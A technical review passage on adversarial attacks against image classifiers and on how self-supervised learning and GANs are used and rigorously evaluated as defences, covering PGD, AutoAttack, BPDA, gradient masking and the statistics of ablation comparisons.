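# Self-supervised learning and GANs as defences against adversarial inputs: evidence and limits

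## Adversarial inputs, pretext tasks and GANs

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually within a small limit, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers also call these inputs adversarial examples or adversarial samples. The standard target is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a class such as "cat" or "truck". The attacker shifts each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the classifier returns a different class, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe how one altered image often misleads several models with different architectures and training data, so an attacker can prepare it on their own model.

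Some defences against adversarial inputs use self-supervised learning or generative adversarial networks (GANs), both of which need few or no human labels. Self-supervised learning trains a network on tasks whose answers come from the data itself. A GAN is a pair of networks trained together to produce new images that resemble a given collection. Researchers developed both methods for other purposes and later adapted them to defence.

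### What an attacker computes

Write x for the input, y for its correct class, θ for the weights of the model, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ, with one entry per pixel, that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖δ‖ determines what it limits. Under the max norm (written ℓ∞), it caps the change to any single pixel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. The budget has to be small for the problem to make sense, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues,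 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*).

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes suffice. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the score decides the class. To lower the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. Each pixel then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight, all in the same direction, and the score moves by

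ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the weights average 0.05 in absolute value, and ε = 0.1, the attack shifts the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. A clean image that scored +2, which means 88% confidence in the right class under a logistic model, then scores −1.92, and the confidence drops to 13%. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, and every weight has the same absolute value, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.14. The attacker's shift is √784 = 28 times larger than this, and the ratio grows with the number of pixels.

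Goodfellow and his co-authors ran this attack on a logistic model that separates 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. This is a large budget, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. For deep networks, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and set δ = ε × sign(gradient). This fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient computation. At the same budget, it made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network of that kind trained on images with random noise of equal size added still misclassified 86.2%.

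The arithmetic behind the linear explanation is exact for linear models, but whether it also explains the weakness of deep networks is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks switch between linear pieces more often along the FGSM direction than along random directions, the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. FGSM works whether or not that explanation is right, but making a deep network less linear may not repair it.

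Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many small gradient-sign steps and, after each one, pulls the result back inside the budget. Mądry and his colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### Adversarial training and its costs

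Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the trainer solves

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns. For each batch of labelled images, the trainer attacks every image using the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for lowering the whole expression when the functions are smooth. Common networks are not smooth everywhere, and an attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

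The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is computing time. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and his co-authors used seven attack steps per training image, each requiring a gradient pass. With the pass that updates the weights, this is roughly eight times the work of ordinary training. The networks must also be large. Small networks that were accurate after ordinary training assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD.

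Adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, a wide network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. A 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 45.8%. These are early results for the method, from 2017. The drop in clean accuracy also varies with the task. On MNIST it was only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and in the earlier experiments FGSM training slightly raised clean accuracy. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes a common compromise, which adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones.

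Finally, a model can overfit to the attack it trained on. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on FGSM inputs, but Mądry and his co-authors later found that networks trained this way at large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD. A one-step attack produces such a narrow set of alterations that the network can learn to recognise them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a symptom called label leakage, in which some models classify the attacked images more accurately than the clean ones. The budget used in training also matters, since the MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 held up to that value but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after.

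### Pretext tasks

Adversarial training needs a label for every image, because its formula includes the label y. A pretext task is a training task that instead uses labels a program generates from the data. Its purpose is to train a useful encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features. A small extra network, called a head, uses those features to predict the pretext labels. The classifier can use the same features.

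In rotation prediction, the program makes four copies of each image, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the head predicts each copy's rotation. The label is the angle the program chose. To detect that a dog is upside down, the features have to encode something about legs, heads and ground. The task is useless on images that look the same from every side, as *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) points out. In a jigsaw task, the program cuts the image into tiles and shuffles them, and the label is the shuffled order. In masked reconstruction, the program hides part of the image and the network fills it in, with the hidden pixels as the target. Shi, Holtz and Mishne use a related task, in which they add random noise to an image and penalise the squared difference between the network's reconstruction and the original.

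Contrastive learning asks which images belong together. From one image the program usually makes two versions, for example by cropping and recolouring, and treats them as a positive pair. Versions of different images form negative pairs. With z for the features of one version, z⁺ for those of its partner, and Φ for a positive score that measures how well two feature lists match, the loss is

−log [ Φ(z, z⁺) / Σⱼ Φ(z, zⱼ) ],

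where the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives. Suppose the partner scores 9 and nine negatives score 1 each. The fraction is 9/18 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the partner's score to 81, the fraction becomes 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.11. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of loss with a different positive pair, a clean image and its own adversarial version. Shi and colleagues also use a simpler task, label consistency, which drops the negatives and penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for two versions of one image. On its own that loss would be satisfied by a network that gives the same answer to everything; the ordinary classification loss beside it prevents this.

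Of these losses, only the variant with adversarial pairs includes an attack. Chen and his co-authors expect benefits because features that capture the content of an image should depend less on faint pixel patterns. Only measurements under attack can show whether this hypothesis is correct.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN in 2014. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the real collection. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

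minimise over G, maximise over D: average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z.

GAN training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator gives its images higher scores. This training uses no class labels. For a fixed generator and an image x, the best possible discriminator returns the density of real images at x divided by the sum of the real and generated densities. It returns 0.75 where real images are three times as dense as generated ones. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the best discriminator returns one half everywhere, and neither network can improve.

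In practice, designers usually train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, and log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat. When D(G(z)) is 0.01, the gradient of log D(G(z)) is 99 times as large.

The proof that the generator reaches the real distribution assumes that training can adjust the distributions freely. Real training adjusts network weights instead, and it often oscillates without converging. Its most common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different values of z to the same output or a few similar outputs. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, calls complete collapse rare and partial collapse common, for instance when many of the images show different views of one dog. He attributes it to the order of the two optimisations. If the discriminator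 is held fixed, the generator does best by mapping every z to the image that the discriminator rates most real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator switches to another.

When a GAN used as a defence has mode collapse, its generator cannot produce some natural images. A GAN also generates samples without giving an explicit probability for an image, so a defender cannot directly compute how likely a suspicious input is.

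### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Adversarial inputs, adversarial training and GANs share the word "adversarial" and a mathematical form, and papers use the same terms for different things. Mądry and his co-authors use "adversarial loss" for the loss on attacked inputs, while GAN papers use it for the part of a training loss that rewards outputs the discriminator classifies as real. The machine-learning conference NIPS held a workshop on "adversarial training" in 2016, and its invited talk was about how to train a GAN. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) gives the simplest way to tell adversarial training from GAN training, which is to check what the maximisation runs over.

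| Term | What the maximising side changes | What the minimising side changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | The pixels of one input | Nothing; the model stays fixed | An input that the model misreads |
| Adversarial training | The pixels of the training inputs | The classifier's weights | A classifier that is harder to mislead within the budget |
| GAN loss | The discriminator's weights | The generator's weights | A generator of realistic samples |

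A GAN loss alone gives no robustness to adversarial inputs, because it includes no perturbation δ or limit on its size, and the discriminator trains on real and generated images, not on images altered by an attacker. The discriminator is also a neural network and can itself be attacked. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in the GAN paper that a network can confidently recognise a class in an image with none of its visible attributes. The 2014 study of FGSM tested the wider idea that learning to model the data protects a classifier. It attacked a generative model of digits, a type of Boltzmann machine, whose error rate rose from 0.88% on clean images to 97.5% under attack at ε = 0.25. That model was not a GAN, and the study left open whether some other form of generative training might help.

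### Where either tool can enter a defence

Chen and colleagues divide defences into those that harden the model and those that process the input. Hardening changes either the training loss or the training data. In the basic pattern for changing the loss, given by Shi and colleagues, training minimises the classification loss plus α times the pretext loss, and the classification and pretext heads share one encoder. A GAN loss can also be added, with a discriminator that learns to distinguish the classifier's outputs on clean images from its outputs on attacked ones, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable.

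A designer can also change the data that the classifier trains on. A GAN can supply extra images, or its generator can produce adversarial inputs. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes earlier systems that train a network to produce adversarial inputs against a fixed classifier. One of them uses a discriminator to keep the altered images close to the originals. Self-supervised learning can also provide attacks, because maximising a contrastive loss doesn't require class labels.

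A purifier alters each input at prediction time, before the classifier receives it, to remove any adversarial change. One GAN version replaces the input with the closest image the generator can produce, on the theory that natural images lie on a thin surface, the data manifold, and that attacks push inputs off it. The self-supervised version by Shi and his co-authors runs PGD in reverse, adjusting the pixels in small steps to lower the pretext loss. Both versions leave the classifier's weights unchanged but add computation to every prediction. They can also hide or distort the gradients that a standard attack follows (gradient masking), so a fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the purifier and aimed at the whole system.

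A detector rejects the input instead of repairing it, a distinction Liu (2019) also draws in *GanDef*. It can flag an input when the pretext loss is unusually high or when the input is far from the nearest image the generator can make. Any threshold on either score will also reject some clean inputs. Mode collapse makes these false rejections more common in GAN-based detectors, because a natural image of a kind the generator never produces is far from everything it can make.

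## Setting the threat and testing the defence

A robust accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which attacker it refers to. "60% robust accuracy" could refer to an attacker who changes each pixel by at most 2/255 and does not know about the defence, or to one who changes each pixel by up to 8/255 and has a copy of the whole system. A threat model specifies the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), against an attacker with full access to the system, as an example of a complete claim.

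### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know nothing about the defence, know only the classifier, or know the whole system. Papers call these levels black-box, gray-box and white-box, but define them differently. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who is unaware of the defence, even one who can compute the classifier's gradients. Its gray-box attacker can run the defence but cannot compute gradients through it. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a purifier, uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier but not the purifier. That attacker would be black-box under the definition in *Keep It Real*.

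It is safer to list what the attacker has. Athalye and colleagues list the possibilities: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the random numbers used at prediction time (their values or only their distribution), and permission to query the system, with either full scores or just the top label in return. They argue that a threat model is believable only if the attacker has at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. The threat model should not cap the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

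Results against an attacker who ignores the defence are weak evidence that it works. Mixup inference, a defence from 2020, blends each input with randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's scores over the blends. On one CIFAR-10 model it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.5% to 63.4%, but the attack had targeted only the classifier. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) computed gradients through the blending step as well, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, about the same as without the defence.

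### The order of attacks

Testing starts with the attacks that take little compute, mainly because they expose mistakes in the ones that take more. Surviving only FGSM, which takes the least, is very little evidence that a defence works. The FGSM result is still worth keeping, because PGD should always be at least as effective an attack. If it is not, something is wrong with the PGD run.

PGD with restarts comes next. Each restart begins at a different random point inside the budget, and an image counts as broken if any restart succeeds. The attack needs enough steps to converge, and Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which evaluates purifiers for images of web pages, checks convergence directly by running the attack for longer and seeing whether accuracy changes. Continuing to 180 steps on 20 pages lowered accuracy by 2.5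 points for one purifier and by 15 points for another, with an interval for the second that extended to a 30-point drop. The shorter attack had clearly not converged on the second purifier.

PGD can also fail because of its settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to a fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0. The first class then has a probability of 84%, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. If the designer multiplies all scores by 100, every decision stays the same, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore use a loss based on a ratio of score differences,

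DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (largest score − third-largest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct class. It equals −2/3 in this example before and after the multiplication. On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, their improved PGD left 79.7% with cross-entropy and 41.2% with a targeted form of the new loss. The improved version, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if too few recent moves have raised the loss, and then continues from the best point so far.

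AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of these losses, along with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack, using only the classifier's scores. All settings are fixed in advance. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, which is a stricter test than reporting the best single attack. For another CIFAR-10 model, the original paper had reported 58.6% robustness. The two most effective attacks left 33.6% and 31.2% of images correctly classified, and only 29.4% survived all four.

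Transfer and query attacks do not need the defended system's gradients. A transfer attack prepares the images on another model, and a query attack such as Square Attack uses the system's outputs to adjust them. Both are normally weaker than a gradient attack with full access, so they serve as a check on it. A randomised defence can disrupt a query attack because the output for the same image keeps changing. Croce and Hein handle this by accepting a change only if it lowers the defence's score on average over 20 runs.

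The last test is an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping it as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the complete system, with a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. They tested a defence with one detector for each class, which rejects an image when the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. Its designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of all the wrong-class detectors, which wasted much of the budget because only one of those scores mattered. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, pushed the classifier towards it, and then raised only that class's detector score. This reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images.

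AutoAttack cannot replace this step, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test. It does not apply directly to systems that reject inputs. It also only partly succeeded against two of the four defences that both groups examined, while Tramèr and colleagues broke those two completely.

### Gradients through a purifier

An adaptive attack on a purifier must account for how changes to the input alter the purified image, but some purifiers have no useful derivative. For example, a purifier might round each pixel to one decimal place before a classifier reads a single pixel and returns class A above 0.55 and class B below it. A pixel at 0.56 rounds to 0.6, so the system returns A. Every input between 0.55 and 0.65 also rounds to 0.6, so the purifier's slope at 0.56 is zero. The chain rule multiplies this slope by the classifier's slope, so the overall gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel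 unchanged. Yet lowering the pixel by 0.03, which is within a budget of 8/255, gives 0.53, which rounds to 0.5 and changes the class to B.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, gets the attack moving again. The attacker runs the real purifier g on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. When g returns something close to its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

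gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f(u), taken at u = g(x).

In the rounding example, the attacker computes u = 0.6. The classifier's score for A, say u − 0.55, rises with u, so the attacker lowers the pixel. Three steps of 0.01 bring it to 0.53. The gradient is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. The real purifier must stay in the forward pass; replacing it in both passes made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

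Some purifiers require a closer approximation for computing gradients. Thermometer encoding replaces a pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Because the encoding changes in steps, Athalye and colleagues used a gradual ramp to compute its gradient. With this approximation, BPDA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% for perturbations within 0.031, compared with 50% under the attack proposed with the defence. Räber and his co-authors instead train a small network to imitate the purifier and take the gradient through that network.

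A purifier may also search for its output, such as the nearest image a generator can make. Differentiating through the search can make gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues suggest writing the input as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the purifier would leave unchanged, and then searching over z. Images found this way would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but the attack on the working system, which used BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time.

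### Averaging over randomness

Randomness causes a different problem. If a purifier adds fresh noise on every run, the gradient from one run describes a system the attacker will never face again. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several runs at the same input before each step:

gradient estimate = (1/k) × sum over i = 1, …, k of the gradient of f with random draw rᵢ.

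Averaging over k runs reduces the random error by a factor of the square root of k, so the 20 runs that Croce and Hein use reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. Athalye and colleagues needed only 10 runs against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to reduce its accuracy to 0% within a budget of 0.031.

Running an attack many times in the hope that one run succeeds does not replace averaging gradients at each step. ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 35% accuracy under PGD with BPDA, but 15% when Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at every step. Averaging is unnecessary if a purifier's random seed is fixed and the attacker knows it, as in one of the tests in *PurSAMERE*, because the purifier is then deterministic. A designer who later deploys the same purifier with fresh noise has a different system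 and needs to test it again.

### Signs of gradient masking

Rounding, random noise and long searches can all hide the gradient without making the classifier any harder to fool. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest this has happened:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than a gradient attack with full access.
- An attack with no limit on its budget fails on some images.
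- Random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke it. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' full-access attack, but only 67% on images prepared against a different model. Croce and Hein found the same pattern in k-Winners-Take-All, which was designed to spoil gradients. Their best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 32.3%, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

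The budget check is easy to apply to *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, which uses budgets from 8/255 to 128/255. The largest budget is enough to turn any picture grey, so if a classifier still seems accurate there, the attack is faulty. Tramèr and colleagues add another warning sign, which is an adaptive attack that does no better than one aimed at the undefended classifier. They also became suspicious of a detector when PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with one common loss and on over 32% with another, since such losses usually give similar results. The discrepancy arose because the code omitted the sign operation that defines ℓ∞ PGD.

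Any one of these signs is reason enough to distrust a result. Their absence removes some doubt, but a defence's apparent robustness may still come from masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises treating the list as proof, especially for defences that inject random noise into the network. The paper that proposed the list had said that it might not cover every case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide, likewise calls the items on its checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

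### How earlier defences fared

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed robustness against an attacker with full access. They left out defences with a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven of the nine relied on designs that spoiled the gradients an attacker would use. The attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up to their original claims, though one had claimed only about 15% accuracy within a budget of 0.015.

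By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences tested them with their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They aimed to show that the original tests had been inadequate, which did not necessarily require reducing accuracy to zero. For most of the thirteen, accuracy dropped to that of a baseline model without the defence. They contacted the designers of all thirteen, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

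Tramèr and colleagues picked these thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so "thirteen out of thirteen" is not an estimate of the failure rate across the field. Croce and Hein's larger survey is more useful for that, although it covers only defences whose designers supplied models or code. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for 8. Among nine randomised models, it was more than 10 points for seven. Most models therefore lost only a few points, and the most robust ones used variants of adversarial training. A minority of defences had the large errors, and a reader could not have identified those defences from their published accuracy alone.

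### Exact gradients for iterative purifiers

The newer purifiers clean an image in hundreds of small steps. Diffusion models add noise to the image and then remove it gradually. Energy-based models use a network that gives natural images a low score, or energy, and move the image towards lower energy, adding some random noise along the way. An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to compute it back through every step. Storing the intermediate calculations quickly exhausts a graphics card's memory, so evaluators often used approximations instead.

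Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid the memory problem with gradient checkpointing. On the forward pass, the attack saves only the image and the noise at each step. On the backward pass, it works from the last step to the first, recomputing each step from its saved image to obtain the gradient, so the graphics card never holds more than one step's calculations. Checkpointing roughly doubles the running time, but ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory at around 150 steps, and the energy-based purifier takes 1,500.

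One study compared the exact gradient with BPDA on 510 CIFAR-10 images, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and averaging 20 gradients per step for both.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy under BPDA | Robust accuracy under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, continuous-time version | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Diffusion, discrete-time version | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based, smooth version | 49.8% | 6.1% |

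BPDA had been the standard answer to purifiers with awkward gradients, so these gaps matter for older results too. The energy-based case shows where the approximation goes wrong. Without its noise, one purification step subtracts a multiple c of the energy's gradient from the image. The derivative of that step is

identity − c × (second derivative of the energy).

BPDA with the identity drops the second term at each of the 1,500 steps. If the energy network is piecewise linear, the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the exact gradient is no better than BPDA. Du and colleagues therefore trained a version with smooth activation functions, and the 6.1% is the result for that version. This result casts doubt on the original network's published robust accuracy of 54.9% under BPDA, but does not provide a directly measured replacement for that figure.

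Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) make the same point in *TARO* about purifiers that optimise the image at prediction time. An attack that skips this optimisation loop, or ignores the second derivatives in it, tests an easier system than the one in use and can greatly overstate the purifier's robustness. This also applies to a purifier that lowers a self-supervised loss by gradient steps.

A test can also underestimate a defence. A random purifier sometimes misclassifies an image by chance, and an attack that stops at the first such failure counts it as a success. Du and colleagues save the attacked images and score each one again by averaging over 50 fresh purification runs. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, was reported to leave 46.9% accuracy. In their rerun with averaged scoring, it left 61.6%, while the exact-gradient attack left 42.8%. Averaging also makes the estimate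 less variable. In three trials on the same 60 images, the standard deviation was 5.4 points with one run per image and 1.7 points with 50.

At least one recent purifier has kept some accuracy under stronger tests. Räber and his co-authors attacked purifiers that compress an image and reconstruct it. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy with one compression model was 8.6% in its low-realism setting and 21.2% when it was set to produce realistic detail. They tried several substitutes for the gradient and concluded that gradient masking did not explain the difference. But their attacks used ten PGD steps by default, far fewer than the hundred or more in the evaluations above. The realistic setting may still do better under a longer attack, but 21.2% is best read as an upper limit on its accuracy.

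### The four-arm comparison

When a defence combines self-supervised learning with a GAN, the designer needs to test four versions, or arms, of the same system to find out how much each part contributes. One arm has neither part, one has only self-supervision, one has only the GAN, and one has both. If the system also uses adversarial training, all four arms use it.

The next table lists re-evaluations of defences that were originally tested without such a comparison. Each defence had been added to an adversarially trained model and seemed to improve it until someone attacked the combination properly. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

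| Added defence | Combination, designers' attack | Combination, stronger attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | about 50% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

Two of the combinations did worse than adversarial training alone, probably because the model overfitted to the training attack. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net weakened that attack, so the model was trained on inputs that were too easy. A GAN or self-supervised purifier could have the same effect if it is part of the training loop.

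ME-Net also shows why the parts of a defence need separate tests. Tramèr and colleagues took the version without adversarial training, removed the reconstruction step that cleans the input, and attacked the classifier alone. Their attacks lowered its accuracy to 10% but no further, compared with 15% for the full defence. Most of this small robustness therefore came from training on damaged images rather than from cleaning the input at prediction time. Someone who tested only the full defence would probably have attributed it to the cleaning.

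The arms need equal resources. If the GAN arm trains on a million generated images, the arm without a GAN should get as many training updates, perhaps on ordinary augmented images. All arms need the same labelled images, extra unlabelled data and tuning effort. A purifier uses additional computing time on every prediction, so the arm without one should be allowed the same extra time, for example to run a larger classifier or average over several copies of the input. Each arm also needs its own adaptive attack, because reusing images prepared against the baseline would test the other three arms only against a transfer attack.

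Write A₀, A_S, A_G and A_SG for the robust accuracies with neither part, self-supervision only, the GAN only, and both. The interaction is

I = A_SG − A_S − A_G + A₀.

Suppose accuracy is 40% with neither part, 45% with self-supervision alone, 46% with the GAN alone and 49% with both. The parts add 5 and 6 points separately but only 9 together, so the interaction is −2 points and their benefits overlap. The combination is still 3 points better than the GAN alone, which may be all a builder cares about, but only a positive interaction would support a claim that the two parts reinforce each other.

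### How many images the comparison needs

An interaction is harder to measure than a single accuracy, because the errors of four measurements add up. With n test images and a true accuracy p, the standard error of one arm is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, this is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. If the four arms are independent and all near 50%, the variance of the interaction is four times as large and its standard error twice as large:

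standard error of I = 2 × √(0.25/n).

This gives a standard error for the interaction of 3.2 points on 1,000 images and 1.0 point on 10,000. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, so an interaction of −2 points would be indistinguishable from zero on 1,000 images and barely distinguishable on 10,000. The difference between two arms has a smaller standard error, 2.2 points on 1,000 images and 0.7 on 10,000.

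Running all four arms on the same images usually improves precision, because an image that is hard for one arm tends to be hard for the others. Score each arm 1 for a correct answer under attack and 0 for an error, and compute for every image

d = (both) − (self-supervision only) − (GAN only) + (neither).

The average of d is the interaction, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. If every pair of arms has the same correlation ρ and the same variance, the earlier standard error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 it halves, to 1.6 points on 1,000 images and 0.5 on 10,000. Real correlations will differ from pair to pair, and some patterns can increase the error, so the evaluator should calculate it from the values of d. A table of four percentages is not enough for this, because the calculation requires the result for each image.

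Retraining a network with a different random seed changes its accuracy a little, and using more test images does not remove this variation. If its standard deviation is half a point in each arm, a comparison with one training run per arm has an extra standard error of 1.0 point in the interaction. The remedy is to train each arm several times and report the spread.

Exact attacks on iterative purifiers make these tests slow. Du and colleagues needed nine days for one experiment with 510 images on the continuous-time diffusion purifier. At that rate, 10,000 images would take about 176 days for a single arm. With 510 images and independent arms, the standard error of an interaction is 4.4 points. That is precise enough to expose a defence that loses 40 points under a better attack, but far too imprecise to show whether two modest improvements reinforce each other.

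## Adding a pretext task to training

A pretext task can enter the training of a robust classifier in two ways. It can supply an extra loss during adversarial training, which then minimises

classification loss on attacked images + λ × pretext loss,

where λ sets the weight of the pretext task. Alternatively, the designer can train the encoder on the pretext task first, with an attack inside the training loop but no class labels, and then fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on labelled images.

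Both designs produce an ordinary classifier, with no step that cleans the input at prediction time. PGD and AutoAttack can therefore use the true gradients of the whole system, which avoids most of the difficulties of testing purifiers. The remaining concern is attack strength, because most results from 2019 to 2021 rely on 20-step PGD, which tends to give robust accuracy a few points higher than AutoAttack does.

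### One training step

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, used rotation prediction as the extra loss. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, their training program does the following:

1. It adds random noise within the budget of 8/255 to every image.
2. It runs ten PGD steps of about 2/255 each, changing the pixels to raise the classification loss plus the rotation loss.
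3. It passes the attacked images to the classification head and computes the loss against the true classes.
4. It makes the four rotated copies of each attacked image and averages the rotation head's loss over them.
5. It multiplies the rotation loss by λ = 0.5, adds it to the classification loss, and updates the encoder and both heads.

At test time the rotation head plays no part, and the attack maximises only the classification loss.

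In step 2, the attack can maximise the classification loss, the pretext loss or both. Including the pretext loss takes more compute because every PGD step must also process the rotated copies. Using only the pretext loss would remove the need for labels, but it can produce inputs that barely affect the classifier.

The linear digit classifier with 784 pixels shows why. An attack aimed at its score shifted that score by 3.92. If the attack instead targets a linear pretext head whose weights have signs unrelated to those of the classifier's weights, the pixel changes are random relative to the classifier. They typically shift its score by only 0.14, as random noise did. Goodfellow and his co-authors found that training on random noise gave almost no protection. In a deep network the two heads share an encoder, so their gradients will overlap more than this, but not necessarily enough to protect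 the classifier.

### What the rotation loss added

Hendrycks and his co-authors tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.2% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial, with rotation loss | 83.5% | 50.4% |

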